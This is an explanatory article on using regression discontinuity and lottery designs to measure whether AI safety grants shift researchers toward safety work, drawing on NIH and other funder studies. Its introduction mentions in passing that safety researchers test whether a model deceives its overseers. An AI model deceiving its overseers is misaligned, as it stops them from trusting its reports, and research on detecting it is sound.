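# Regression discontinuity and lottery designs for measuring the effects of AI safety grants

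## Why is it hard to tell what a safety grant changed?

Regression discontinuity and lottery designs are two methods for estimating how a research grant affects its recipient. A regression discontinuity design compares applicants who scored just above a funder's cutoff with those who scored just below it. A lottery design compares the winners and losers of a draw. Economists have used both to study public funders of science such as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the same methods might show whether AI safety grants lead people to do more safety research.

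AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Much of it is called alignment, which the UK government's AI Security Institute describes as developing AI systems that operate according to people's goals, without unintended or harmful behaviour. Researchers may, for example, test whether a model deceives its overseers or develop methods for understanding what happens inside it.

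Most of the grant money comes from philanthropy. Coefficient Giving, the largest giver, reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Governments also give. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, whose backers include other governments, charities and AI companies, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. Companies provide most of the money for some funds, such as the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. That fund started in 2023 with more than $10 million and is listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

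These funders want more than the papers their money pays for. Coefficient Giving writes of "seeding a larger, more robust field", so that organisations can make good use of later funding. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants, offers up to $200,000 to people switching to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. The case for such grants rests mostly on what recipients do after the money runs out. The outcome to measure is therefore research direction, meaning what a researcher works on. One measure is the share of their papers after the grant period that concern AI safety. A funder learns little from a high share during the grant period, because the recipient is being paid to do safety work.

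### The missing comparison

Suppose a fund supports some applicants and rejects the rest. A few years later, the funded applicants devote 80% of their papers to safety and the rejected applicants devote 40%. If the funded applicants would have reached 70% without the grant, its effect on them is 10 percentage points, even though the gap between the two groups is 40.

That 70% is the counterfactual: what the same applicant would have done had the funding decision gone the other way. Nobody observes it, because each applicant gets only one decision. The other 30 points of the gap are selection bias, the difference between the two groups that would have existed even if none of these people had received a grant. In general, write Y₁ for an applicant's safety share with a grant and Y₀ for the same applicant's share without one. Then, averaging over each group:

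observed gap = (Y₁ − Y₀ for the funded) + (Y₀ for the funded − Y₀ for the rejected)

In the example, this is 40 = (80 − 70) + (70 − 40). The 80 and the 40 come from the data, and every method in this field is an attempt to estimate the 70 credibly.

The size of the effect matters for how a funder spends. If each hypothetical grant costs $100,000, the fund pays $250,000 for each researcher's worth of work it moves into safety with an effect of 40 percentage points, and $1 million with an effect of 10 points.

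Selection bias can arise even when reviewers do their job well. They look for committed people with good prospects, and the better they are at finding them, the more of the grantees' work would have happened without the grant. A fund with perfect judgement of commitment could pick only excellent people who would have done the work anyway, and so change nothing. A UK government report that assessed 107 evaluations of research and innovation programmes lists this as a common difficulty, because criteria that aim at funding excellence create selection bias. The bias can also make a grant's effect look too small. A fund that favours outsiders with little chance of breaking in alone might pick people who are less likely than the rejected applicants to do the work without a grant, and then the raw gap between the two groups would understate the effect.

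A rejected applicant may still get money for the same work from another source or in a later round. This money is called crossover funding, and it belongs in the counterfactual. For example, FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that its commitments for 2025 came from a group of supporters including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If one of them had declined, the others might have covered some of the difference. A grant can therefore pay for important work and still have a small effect, because somebody else would have paid for it.

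### Why control variables and self-reports fall short

The obvious repair is to compare like with like. Frontier Economics' *Counterfactuals for Research and Innovation Evaluation* (2024), a review for the UK's main public research funder, found that difference-in-differences was the most common approach in the studies it examined, sometimes in combination with matching. Difference-in-differences takes the change among grantees from before the grant to after it, and subtracts the change among people without one. The invented fund shows what this can and cannot fix, once its applicants have a past:

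| Share of papers on safety | Before applying | Later, without a grant | Later, with a grant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Funded applicants | 50% | 70% (unobserved) | 80% |
| Rejected applicants | 30% | 40% | unobserved |

Grantees rose by 30 points and rejected applicants by 10, so the method gives an effect of 20. This is closer than 40, but still double the true effect of 10. The subtraction removed the head start that grantees already had, but grantees were also moving into safety faster and would have continued to do so without the grant. The method assumes that both groups would have moved at the same rate without grants, which is hard to rely on because people often apply when they have decided to change direction.

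Matching can also mislead, because reviewers may act on differences the analyst can't see. An analyst pairs each grantee with a rejected applicant who has the same degree, a similar institution, as many citations and the same past share of safety papers. The more closely the two match, the harder it is to explain why only one was funded. If it was luck, the comparison is a good one. But a reviewer may have noticed that one applicant had thought about the problem for years and the other had applied because funding was available. Reviewers can see motivation and promise in a proposal, an interview or a reference letter, but publication data don't record them. Matching on more variables helps only if those variables capture what the reviewers acted on.

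Controlling for reviewers' evaluations can bring an estimate closer to a grant's true effect. Gush, Jaffe and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output*, did this when they compared funded and unfunded applicants to New Zealand's Marsden Fund, a public fund for basic research. The evaluations capture much of what reviewers saw, but the analyst must still assume how later output rises with the score, and can't control for a panel's unrecorded reasons for departing from the scores.

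Simple comparisons are sometimes accurate. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) estimated the effect of the NIH's standard research grants with an ordinary regression and with an instrumental-variable method, which uses only the part of the funding decisions that the score cutoff explains. Both methods found that a grant worth roughly $1.7 million led to only one additional publication. But they needed the second method to show that the first was reliable in this case, and the outcome they measured was the number of papers. Commitment to a topic probably affects what people choose to work on more than how much they publish.

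Grantees' own accounts are weak evidence of what a grant changed, though asking for them is cheap, fast and common in the field. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 programmes that bring people into AI safety, found that none had published a comparison group, and that every programme that mentioned a counterfactual had asked its participants to supply it. A grantee who hopes for a renewal has a reason to credit the grant generously, and even a candid one has to guess what they would have done without it.

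Other fields have checked how well people do this. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021), in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, studied three American employment and welfare programmes that had assigned people at random, which allowed credible estimates of their effects. They checked whether participants who rated a programme as more helpful belonged to the groups it had helped more. In two experiments they found essentially no relationship. In the third, Connecticut's Jobs First programme, they found a modest positive relationship, strongest among older participants, which they suspect is due to a better-worded question.

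In *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, Smith, Whalley and Wilcox found that participants' ratings in one of these experiments were correlated with how much service they had received, how well they were doing afterwards, and how much had changed since before the programme, rather than with the programme's effect. A safety grantee who judged by the before-and-after change would credit a grant with all 30 points of a rise from 50% to 80%. Researchers differ from job-seekers, and some know their alternatives well. Someone who turned down a signed job offer to take a grant, for example, can give useful evidence about what they would have done without it, though their answer still needs checking. An average of several hundred answers to "would you have done this anyway?" is not an estimate of the grants' effect.

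### Two ways round the problem

In *Building Programme Evaluation into the Design of Public Research-Support Programmes*, Jaffe (2002) argued that funders could reduce the selection problem by partly randomising their grants, or by recording the rankings they use and sharing them with researchers.

Rankings help because applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff are similar. Suppose a fund scores its applications and pays from the top down until the budget runs out. The applicant ranked 40th gets a grant and the one ranked 41st does not, though reviewers rated them almost equally and a slightly different panel might have swapped them. The 41st is a near-miss applicant, meaning a rejected applicant whose score was close to the cutoff. What near-miss applicants go on to do is a reasonable estimate of what the people just above them would have done without the money. If those just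 above the cutoff later write 78% of their papers on safety and those just below it 68%, the grant plausibly accounts for the 10-point difference. This estimate holds for applicants near the cutoff, but may not apply to the top-ranked applicants, whom other funders would have supported anyway.

A funder can create a comparison group by drawing lots. In partial randomisation, reviewers first reject the weak applications and may fund the outstanding ones directly. The funder then draws lots among the applications that reviewers have judged fundable or cannot tell apart. Because the draw ignores motivation and promise, winners and losers are alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded, though chance can leave the groups uneven in a small draw. A lottery would waste expert judgement if experts could reliably rank the applications in it, but funders already turn down good work. Coefficient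 Giving expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones. According to Manifund, reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications in a $1 million round that the funding platform grantmaking.ai closed in July 2026, and the money went to 33 projects. When there are more fundable applications than grants, the funder has to choose among them somehow, and choosing by lottery helps an analyst estimate what the grants changed.

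### Award, programme and field

A funder who asks whether a grant worked may be asking any of three questions, and a good answer to one can be a bad answer to another.

The narrowest question is how an award affects its recipient. Near-miss comparisons and lotteries estimate this by comparing applicants who won with applicants who lost, not with people who never applied. If a rejection letter discourages people so much that they leave the field, that counts towards the measured effect of the grant, because winners did not get one.

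Announcing a grant programme can change the work of everyone who applies, including those who are rejected. Somebody who spends three weeks writing a proposal on AI deception may read the literature, find a collaborator and carry on with the idea whatever the funder decides. This application effect can be large compared with the effect of the awards. Suppose the invented fund draws 200 applicants and funds 40, and that preparing a proposal moves each applicant's later work 5 points towards safety. Across 200 people, that is 10 researchers' worth of safety work. The awards, at 10 points for each of 40 recipients, add 4. A near-miss or lottery study would measure only the 4, because the people on both sides of the comparison had applied. To measure the 10, the funder would need a comparison with similar researchers who never had the chance to apply, for instance by advertising the call at some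 universities a year before others.

The effect of grants on the field may not equal the sum of their effects on individuals. If a grantee leaves a post at a safety organisation and the organisation hires someone else, the field gains a person even though the grantee's own research direction never changed. Grantees may also compete for scarce mentors and crowd out people who had no grant. Jaffe raises a related worry about "additivity", which is whether public funding increases total spending on research or merely displaces money from other sources. These indirect effects can also bias the comparison between funded and rejected applicants. If a funded applicant hires a rejected one, the share of rejected applicants working on safety rises, so the measured effect of the grant shrinks even though the grant has achieved more.

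Measuring how grants affect a whole field requires comparing it with other fields. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) compared areas of biomedical research, some of which had received more money than others because of quirks in the NIH's peer-review rules. It estimated how many private-sector patents followed from the extra funding. This was possible because the NIH funds many separate areas. AI safety is closer to a single area, with a handful of large funders who all know of one another's grants, so it is hard to say what to compare it with.

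## How can a score cutoff reveal the effect of a grant?

Thistlethwaite and Campbell introduced regression discontinuity in 1960 (*The Local Randomization Framework for Regression Discontinuity Designs*, 2018). Researchers in economics, education and medicine now use it widely.

A fund might score applications from 0 to 100 and give a grant to everyone who scores 70 or more and to nobody else. The score is the running variable, which is the number compared with the cutoff, here 70. The design is called sharp because the score alone determines who gets a grant.

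A plot of each applicant's later safety share against their score probably slopes upwards, because reviewers give high scores to committed people, who would do more safety work with or without a grant. Only applicants to the right of 70 have grants, so no score shows what people do both with and without one, but applicants just either side of 70 have almost the same score. The earlier gap between 68% for near-miss applicants and 78% for those just above the line appears as a jump at 70. If nothing else about the applicants changes abruptly there, the grant must have caused the jump.

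Write X for the score, c for the cutoff and Y for the safety share that the analyst observes. As before, Y₁ and Y₀ are the shares that the same applicant would have with and without a grant. Then:

E[Y₁ − Y₀ | X = c] = lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x]

E[… | X = x] means the average among applicants with score x, and the arrows mean that x approaches the cutoff from above or below. The left side is the effect of a grant on applicants at the cutoff, which nobody can observe, and the right side is the jump in the plot.

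Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik (2019), in *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*, credit Hahn, Todd and van der Klaauw with showing in 2001 when the two sides are equal. The main condition is continuity, which means that the averages of Y₁ and Y₀ must not jump at the cutoff. Applicants who scored 69.9 and 70.1 would then have done nearly the same work if the fund had treated them alike. This condition is much weaker than assuming that all funded and rejected applicants are alike. The condition would fail if the fund also invited everyone who scored 70 or more to a yearly workshop, because the jump would then include the workshop's effect.

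### Fitting a line on each side

Hardly anyone scores exactly 70, so the analyst has to include people with scores somewhat further away, and simply comparing averages then gives the wrong effect. Suppose the safety share rises by half a percentage point for each point of score, the true effect is 10 percentage points, and applicants are spread evenly from 60 to 80. Those above the cutoff average 80.5% and those below it 65.5%. The gap is 15 percentage points, 5 more than the true effect, because the average applicant above the cutoff scored 10 points higher than the average applicant below.

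Local linear regression removes the slope in four steps:

1. Choose a bandwidth h, which is how far from the cutoff an applicant may lie and still count, and drop everybody outside it.
2. Give more weight to applicants near the cutoff. The usual choice is the triangular weight, 1 − |X − c|/h. With a bandwidth of 10, someone 2 points from the line gets a weight of 0.8 and someone 8 points away gets 0.2.
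3. Fit one straight line to the applicants above the cutoff and a separate one to those below.
4. Extend both lines to the cutoff and subtract the lower side's value from the upper side's.

In the example, the lines reach the cutoff at 78% and 68%, which recovers the effect of 10 percentage points. Early studies often fitted curves with terms up to the fourth or fifth power of the score to all the data. Cattaneo and colleagues advise against this. Such curves fit badly at their ends, and each one ends at the cutoff, so applicants with very high or very low scores can swing the estimate.

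The bandwidth matters more than the weights. A wide one brings in more applicants, which makes the estimate more precise, but a straight line may be a poor description of what happens over a wide range of scores. For n applicants and a straight-line fit, the expected squared error is roughly

h⁴B² + V/(nh)

where B depends on how sharply the true curves bend near the cutoff, and V on how much applicants with the same score differ and how many of them score close to the line. The first term grows with the bandwidth and the second shrinks. The sum is smallest at

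h = (V / 4B²)^(1/5) × n^(−1/5)

Standard software estimates B and V from the data and uses this formula to choose the bandwidth, which makes it harder for an analyst to try ten bandwidths and report the most pleasing result. Because of the power of one fifth, a fund would need 32 times as many applicants to halve the best bandwidth. Some bias remains even at the best bandwidth, which makes an ordinary confidence interval misleading, so the software also reports a corrected one.

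Cattaneo and colleagues demonstrate the method on Meyersson's study of the 1994 mayoral elections in Turkey, in which the running variable is the Islamic parties' margin of victory. Fewer young women finished high school in places that elected an Islamic mayor, but those places were already more conservative. At a margin of zero, the estimated share who finished was 3 percentage points higher under an Islamic mayor. The estimate used 795 of the 2,629 municipalities, and its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.3 to 6.3. The design can therefore reverse the sign of a naive comparison and still leave the size of the effect very uncertain.

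### When the line only shifts the odds

Few funders follow their scores mechanically. Staff reject some applications above the cutoff and fund some below it, some winners decline the money, and some rejected applicants reapply and succeed. The design is then called fuzzy, because crossing the cutoff raises the chance of a grant but doesn't fully determine who gets one.

Let D be 1 for an applicant who gets a grant and 0 for one who doesn't. The estimate is the jump in the outcome divided by the jump in funding, a ratio that economists call the Wald estimator:

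effect = (lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x]) / (lim(x↓c) E[D | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[D | X = x])

In an invented example, 75% of applicants just above the cutoff get a grant, as do 15% of those just below it. Later, 52% of the papers by those just above the cutoff are about safety, compared with 46% for those just below. The share of papers on safety is 6 percentage points higher above the cutoff and the chance of funding is 0.60 higher, so the effect of a grant is 6 ÷ 0.60 = 10 percentage points.

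Thinking of 100 typical applicants at the line shows why the division makes sense.

| Type of applicant | Number | Grant if just above? | Grant if just below? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff would fund them either way | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Their funding depends on the line | 60 | Yes | No |
| They would go without either way | 25 | No | No |

Crossing the cutoff changes nothing for 40 of these 100 people, so the average difference of 6 points across all 100 must come entirely from the other 60. Those 60 must therefore have moved by an average of 10 points.

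This reasoning needs two conditions beyond continuity. First, scoring higher must never make an applicant lose a grant, as could happen if the fund set aside money for near misses. Second, crossing the line must affect later work only through the grant. If the fund publishes a list of everyone above the line and employers hire from it, some of the 6 points are due to the list.

Dividing by the funding jump also magnifies errors. An error of 1 point in the outcome jump becomes 1.7 points when the funding jump is 0.60, and 10 points when it is 0.10. In the second volume of *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*, Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik (2023) recommend estimating the jump in funding separately from the effect of crossing the line, which is 6 points here. A reader who sees both can tell whether a large ratio comes from a large change in research or a tiny change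 in funding.

Analysts also need to count grants that applicants win in later rounds. Jacob and Lefgren found that 8% of NIH research-grant applicants who missed the cutoff got the grant in the same round, and 24% got it eventually, mostly by resubmitting. An analyst who ignored the later awards would overstate the jump in funding at the cutoff and so understate the grant's effect.

The estimated effect also depends on whether D includes grants from other funders. If D means a grant from this particular fund, the 10 points are what the fund added, given that rejected applicants could look for money elsewhere. Suppose instead that D means a grant from any source, and that 85% of applicants just above the line and 55% of those just below it end up with one. Dividing the same 6 points by 0.30 then gives an effect of 20 points. Both estimates can be right, because having money raises the outcome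 by 20 points, while the fund's own decision raises it by 10, since half of the applicants it turned down for falling short of the line found money elsewhere. A fund that wants to know what its grants changed needs the 10-point estimate.

### Whose effect is it?

In a fuzzy design, the estimate covers only those applicants near the cutoff whose funding depended on which side of it they fell. The effect on stronger applicants may be quite different. Cattaneo and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which the effect is zero at the cutoff but positive at some scores and negative at others, and data from near the cutoff could not reveal those other effects.

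Resubmission narrows the group further. Jacob and Lefgren point out that someone who is rejected, revises and then wins would have ended up with a grant on either side of the cutoff, so the estimate doesn't capture the grant's effect on that person. The people who remain either failed again or never reapplied. Some may have had weaker projects, and others may not have reapplied because they already had another offer, so the grant would have mattered less to them. Jacob and Lefgren therefore suspect that their estimate is somewhat low even for applicants near the cutoff.

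Whether this is a serious limitation depends on the decision. A funder considering whether to raise its budget by 10% would spend the extra money on applicants near the cutoff, so the effect at the cutoff is the right estimate to use. But it is a poor guide to whether the whole programme should exist.

### Checks on the design

Nobody can test continuity directly, because it concerns what people would have done under the decision they didn't get. But if something other than the grant changes at the cutoff, there is often evidence of it in the data.

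Bunching is the most obvious sign of manipulated scores. If reviewers raise their favourites' scores from 69 to 70, there will be too many applicants just above the line and too few just below. McCrary proposed a test for such a break in 2008, and Frandsen developed one for coarse scores in 2017. A simpler test counts the applicants in a narrow band on each side of the cutoff and compares the split with what even odds would produce. In the Turkish data, 53 municipalities lay within 2 points above the cutoff and 47 within 2 points below, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

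An analyst can also check for a jump at the cutoff in what applicants published before applying, especially in the share of safety papers. A grant cannot change this earlier work, so there should be no jump. Jacob and Lefgren ran this check on applicants' earlier research output. In the Turkish data, Cattaneo and colleagues found no clear jump at the cutoff in any of nine characteristics.

A third check tests a false cutoff, such as 80. The analyst keeps only people who received grants, so that the real effect cannot interfere, and looks for a jump where none should exist. If jumps appear at many false cutoffs, the jump at 70 is weak evidence that the grant had an effect. Analysts also drop the few applicants closest to the real cutoff, whose scores are most likely to have been adjusted, and check whether the result holds.

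Passing these checks is weaker evidence when there are few applicants. With 20 people in the band around the line, a split of 14 to 6 would pass the coin-toss test at the usual 5% level. None of the six false cutoffs in the Turkish data gave a significant jump, but the estimate at one was larger than the estimate at the real cutoff, and the confidence interval at another ran from −10 to 13. A test that noisy would usually miss a false jump of 3 points.

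The bunching test is also useless when the running variable is a rank. Each rank has exactly one applicant, so the counts look smooth across the cutoff however much the panel has interfered with the ranking.

### Reviewers who know where the line will fall

In the textbook case, applicants and reviewers cannot control precisely which side of the cutoff a score lands on. Grant panels often can, because they see the scores when they meet and know roughly how many grants the budget allows. A panel member might argue, for example, that the applicant ranked 12th should be ranked 9th. If panels raise the applicants who seem most committed to safety, the people just above the cutoff will differ from those just below it in their commitment, which also affects the work they do later.

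Cattaneo and colleagues describe the same problem with a scholarship that depends on an exam grade. Pushy parents appeal when their child just misses the cutoff, and their children would have done better later even without the scholarship. These appeals invalidate a design based on the final grades, but not one based on the original grades. A fund can similarly use the first scores, which each reviewer gave before seeing anyone else's and before the panel met.

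This remedy works only if the first scores still produce a jump in funding. In the exam case they do, because every child with a high enough original grade gets the scholarship and only some of the others win an appeal. Similarly, a fund may set a provisional cutoff on the first scores and then move only a few people across it. But if the panel rescores everybody freely and the fund sets its cutoff on the new scores, the chance of a grant may rise steadily with the first score, without a jump, and then the design doesn't apply. Any jump that remains will be smaller. If it falls from 0.60 to 0.25, the same error in the outcome produces an error 2.4 times as large in the estimated effect of a grant.

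Moving the cutoff may also shift everyone's scores, for instance if reviewers become more generous when they know the cutoff is high. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) covers scores that respond to the cutoff. One of its estimation methods assumes rank invariance, meaning that people keep the same order under a high cutoff and a low one. This is plausible when scores mostly reflect lasting differences between people, but it fails when a panel raises particular applicants' scores to get them over the cutoff, because that changes the order.

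### Ranks, rounds and budgets

A rank of 15th means something different among 20 applicants than among 200. The cutoff also varies between rounds, so a fund with $1 million may have a cutoff of 62 in a quiet round and 81 in a busy one. To combine rounds, analysts therefore centre the scores by subtracting each round's cutoff from every score in that round. An applicant who scored 64 in the quiet round and one who scored 83 in the busy round then both have a centred score of +2.

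It helps if nobody knows the cutoff in advance. Jacob and Lefgren note that NIH applicants could not aim for it, because it depended on the budget and on who else applied. Having dozens of separate cutoffs also made it less likely that some other change coincided with all of them.

In rounds where staff departed from the score order, Jacob and Lefgren counted the grants and placed the cutoff where it would have been if staff had followed the scores. If a fund made ten grants, to the applicants ranked 1 to 8, 10 and 13, the cutoff would be at the 10th-ranked applicant, not the 13th. This method treats all grants as the same size. Jacob and Lefgren would have preferred to account for the amounts, but NIH's files did not record how much unsuccessful applicants had requested. The method works well for fellowships of a standard size but badly for a fund whose requests range from $20,000 to $2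 million.

Setting the cutoff exactly at the lowest funded score also creates a small artefact. Every round then has at least one funded applicant at a centred score of zero, so pooling 30 rounds puts at least 30 funded applicants there, which looks like manipulation. Setting the cutoff halfway between the lowest funded score and the highest unfunded score avoids this.

Neither choice helps if the fund sets its budget by looking at particular applications. When a director finds an extra $100,000 because the next person on the list is outstanding, the last winner is no longer comparable with the first loser. To correct for this, an evaluator needs a written record of the budget the fund set before it saw the scores, so that they can compute the cutoff from that budget and treat later additions as exceptions in a fuzzy design.

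The analysis must also use the cutoff from the round in which each application was decided. Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, criticise earlier work on NIH fellowships for using one cutoff per institute and year, although the institutes made their decisions in several rounds each year. Pooling rounds with different cutoffs puts some winners below the supposed cutoff and some losers above it, which makes the jump at the cutoff less sharp.

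After centring, the analyst can pool all rounds into one estimate. *Extrapolating Treatment Effects in Multi-Cutoff Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2018) describes this as a weighted average of the effects at the separate cutoffs, which covers only people near one of them. This average can differ greatly from the effect at any single cutoff. If 80 applicants near a low cutoff gain 4 points each and 20 near a high cutoff gain 14, the pooled estimate is about 6. Pooling also requires a centred score of +2 to mean roughly the same thing in every round, and it won't if one panel spreads its scores from 20 to 95 and another keeps them all between 70 and 85. Dividing scores by their round's spread helps somewhat, but the spread itself depends on who applied.

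Cutoffs that change between rounds can also help estimate the effect of a grant on stronger applicants. Someone who scores 75 would get a grant in a round with a cutoff of 62 but not in one with a cutoff of 81. *Extrapolating Treatment Effects* uses such a gap between two cutoffs in a Colombian student-aid programme to estimate effects away from either one. This requires a further assumption about how the groups facing the two cutoffs differ, for instance that without the programme the difference between them would be the same at every score.

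### Staff who fund out of order

Researchers disagree about how much discretion staff can use before the design stops working. Heggeness and colleagues accept a fuzzy design when staff make a few exceptions near the cutoff, but argue that widespread discretion leaves no real cutoff. They reject the method for NIH's postdoctoral fellowships, where about one decision in eight went against the order of the scores. Jacob and Lefgren, who had used the method on the same kind of fellowship, argue that their estimate stays unbiased even if staff act on unrecorded qualities, because it uses only the part of the funding decisions that the scores explain.

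Jacob and Lefgren have the better argument on the principle. In the invented example above, staff turned away a quarter of the people just above the line and funded 15% of those just below it, and the ratio still gave the right answer. The number of exceptions matters less than whether the chance of funding jumps at the line. A fund that followed its scores at the top and bottom of the list but used judgement in the middle would have few exceptions overall and no cutoff. So the first step with any fund's data is to plot the share of applicants who got a grant against their centred score. If the share goes from 45% to 50% at the line, the fuzzy formula will still produce an estimate, but it will be too unreliable to use.

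### Coarse scores and small windows

Many reviewers score from 1 to 5, perhaps in half points. If the cutoff falls between 3.5 and 4, dozens of applicants share each of these scores, and the fitted lines have to be extended across the half-point gap by guesswork. Ties at the cutoff are a worse problem. If eight people score 4 and the fund can afford only three of them, the score doesn't explain why those three won.
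Choosing them by lottery would create a small experiment, but choosing them by judgement would bring back selection bias.

A common response has been to keep the usual method but cluster the standard errors by score, which means treating everyone with the same score as one block when calculating the uncertainty. Kolesár and Rothe (2016), in *Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs with a Discrete Running Variable*, show that the resulting confidence intervals don't account for a badly fitting line and contain the true effect less often than they should. They offer two replacements that are guaranteed to contain it as often as they should, provided the analyst restricts the shape of the true curve, for instance by limiting how sharply it can bend. The analyst has to justify that limit on other grounds, because it can't be estimated from the data.

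*Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2020) uses the luck in scores to estimate effects. If an applicant's score depends partly on who reviews it, some applicants are above the cutoff by chance, and an analyst who knows how large this noise is can use it to estimate the grant's effect. In simulations with coarse scores, this method gave confidence intervals with good coverage where the standard software did not. It seems well suited to grants, because funders can estimate the noise from how much independent reviewers disagree. But two reviewers may disagree because one of them noticed something real about the applicant, and disagreement counts as noise only if it is unrelated to the applicant's future work.

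The simplest alternative to fitting lines is local randomisation, in which the analyst picks a narrow window around the cutoff and treats the people in it as if a lottery had decided who landed above the cutoff. According to Cattaneo and colleagues, this requires that, within the window, which side a person falls on is unrelated to what they would later do, and that the score itself has no influence on their later work. The plot of outcomes against scores is then flat on each side of the cutoff. This is a stronger assumption than continuity, which allows the plot to slope as long as it doesn't jump.

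In return, the analyst can use a permutation test, which is exact even with a handful of people. Suppose six applicants fall in the window. The three with grants later devote 80%, 70% and 60% of their papers to safety, and the three without devote 50%, 40% and 30%, so the averages differ by 30 points. If the grant had no effect on anyone, each person's share would have been the same whatever the fund decided, so the analyst can shuffle the labels "grant" and "no grant" to see what differences chance alone would produce. There are 20 ways to assign three grants among six people, and only the actual one favours the grant holders by 30 points or more. The probability of so large a difference by chance is therefore 1 in 20, or 0.05. With 15 people on each side there are about 155 million ways, so a computer checks a random sample of them. With three grants among five people there are only 10,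 so the probability can never fall below 0.10 or reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

To choose the window, analysts start close to the cutoff and widen the window while the people on both sides have similar earlier records. Cattaneo and colleagues did this with US Senate elections, where fitted lines had shown that narrowly winning a seat raised a party's vote share in the next election for that seat by 7.4 points. The window they chose contained only 41 elections. A slightly narrower window still gave an effect of 9.1 points, which was very unlikely to be due to chance.

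That is reassuring for elections, where the sides differed by less than a percentage point of the vote. With a five-point scale, the narrowest possible window may span half a point, and applicants who scored 4 may really be more committed than those who scored 3.5. Shuffling cannot correct for that difference. Similar earlier records would be some evidence that the groups are comparable, but in a small window large differences can easily go undetected. Telling people their scores adds another problem, because someone who learns that they narrowly missed may get discouraged or try again with more effort, and the comparison cannot separate either reaction from the effect of the money.

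*The Regression Discontinuity Design* (2019) recommends fitted lines as the default and notes that results from local randomisation apply only to the people in the window. Cattaneo and colleagues think the case for local randomisation is strongest when scores are coarse or observations are few, as in many grant programmes. A small fund may therefore have to rely on local randomisation's stronger assumption because it has too few applicants to avoid it.

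## What have cutoff studies of NIH and other funders found?

Jacob and Lefgren studied applications from 1980 to 2000 for two kinds of NIH award. The standard research grant, or R01, pays for a specific project for up to five years. The postdoctoral fellowship, or F32, pays a stipend for up to three years to someone who has just finished a doctorate.

Reviewers marked each application from 1 (the best) to 5, and the NIH averaged the marks and multiplied by 100 to get a priority score. For research grants it then converted the score into a percentile among recent applications to the same review group, because applications from different groups competed for the same institute's money. Institutes mostly paid in score order. Among F32 applicants, 74% of those on the winning side of the cutoff took up a fellowship, compared with 7% on the losing side. For R01s the figures were 96% and 8% before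 resubmissions narrowed the gap. Jacob and Lefgren used the side of the cutoff as their instrument.

A fellowship raised the number of papers recipients published over the next five years from 4.6 to about 5.3. Jacob and Lefgren describe this as about one extra publication, or roughly 20%, although the rounded figures give an increase of 0.7 papers, or 15%. The fellowship also made recipients 11% more likely to publish anything and 23% more likely to publish five or more papers.

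R01 grants had a smaller effect. In an ordinary regression with controls, recipients published 1.18 more papers over five years than unsuccessful applicants, who published about 14. Only 0.20 of the additional papers were first-author. The instrumental-variable estimate was almost identical but less precise, and even the top of its confidence interval was small compared with 14 papers.

These details and the 20% figure for fellowships come from the 2007 working paper, which covers both awards. Jacob and Lefgren's 2011 article on R01s repeats the main result for those grants, an increase of one publication, or 7%. They published their fellowship analysis separately.

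### Did the losers find other money?

The estimate of one extra paper for $1.7 million compares winning an R01 with the applicant's next best option, which was rarely to go without funding. Jacob and Lefgren suggest that the market for research funding is competitive, so someone who loses an NIH grant moves to another source. They checked which funders the applicants' papers acknowledged. Papers by unsuccessful applicants were less likely to name the NIH, but just as likely to name at least one funder. Winning an R01 also reduced later money from the National Science Foundation (NSF), another large US public funder, though only slightly. Jacob and Lefgren suspect that coauthors and smaller agencies supported the unsuccessful applicants.

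This evidence is suggestive at best. An acknowledgement shows that a paper had some funding, but not how much, so an unsuccessful applicant who used $50,000 of a coauthor's spare funds looks the same as one who replaced the whole grant. The small effect could also mean that money makes little difference to how many papers these applicants write. The distinction matters to funders because if unsuccessful applicants replace the money, research funding as a whole may be very productive even though any single funder's decision changes little. If money makes little difference, cutting everyone's grants would only slightly reduce the number of papers.

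*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) examined directly whether near-miss applicants replaced the lost grant with other funding. The study compared 561 narrow winners with 623 near-miss applicants, all within 5 points of the cutoff. They were junior scientists who had applied for R01s between 1990 and 2005, within three years of their first NIH application. Over the next five years, the near-miss applicants received $0.29 million less per person from the NIH than the winners did, and after that the gap disappeared. They did not get more than the winners from other funders, and they got less from the NSF.

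The average grant in this study was worth $1.3 million, so a gap of $0.29 million suggests that the losers recovered much of the money from the NIH in later rounds. That is still crossover funding, but not from the outside sources that Jacob and Lefgren had in mind. Among applicants who stayed active at the NIH, winners and losers published about the same number of papers over ten years.

If displacement explains the small effects, grants should matter more where there is nowhere else to apply. In *The Impact of Research Grants on Publications and Patents Across Disciplines*, Adda, Oliboni and Ottaviani (2023) studied 13,474 graded applications from 6,665 researchers in Norway, where one research council is the main funder in every field. They counted publications two to four years after each application. In their preferred estimate, a grant added 5.1 articles to the 9.1 that unfunded applicants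 published on average, an increase of 57%, which is about eight times the NIH figure.

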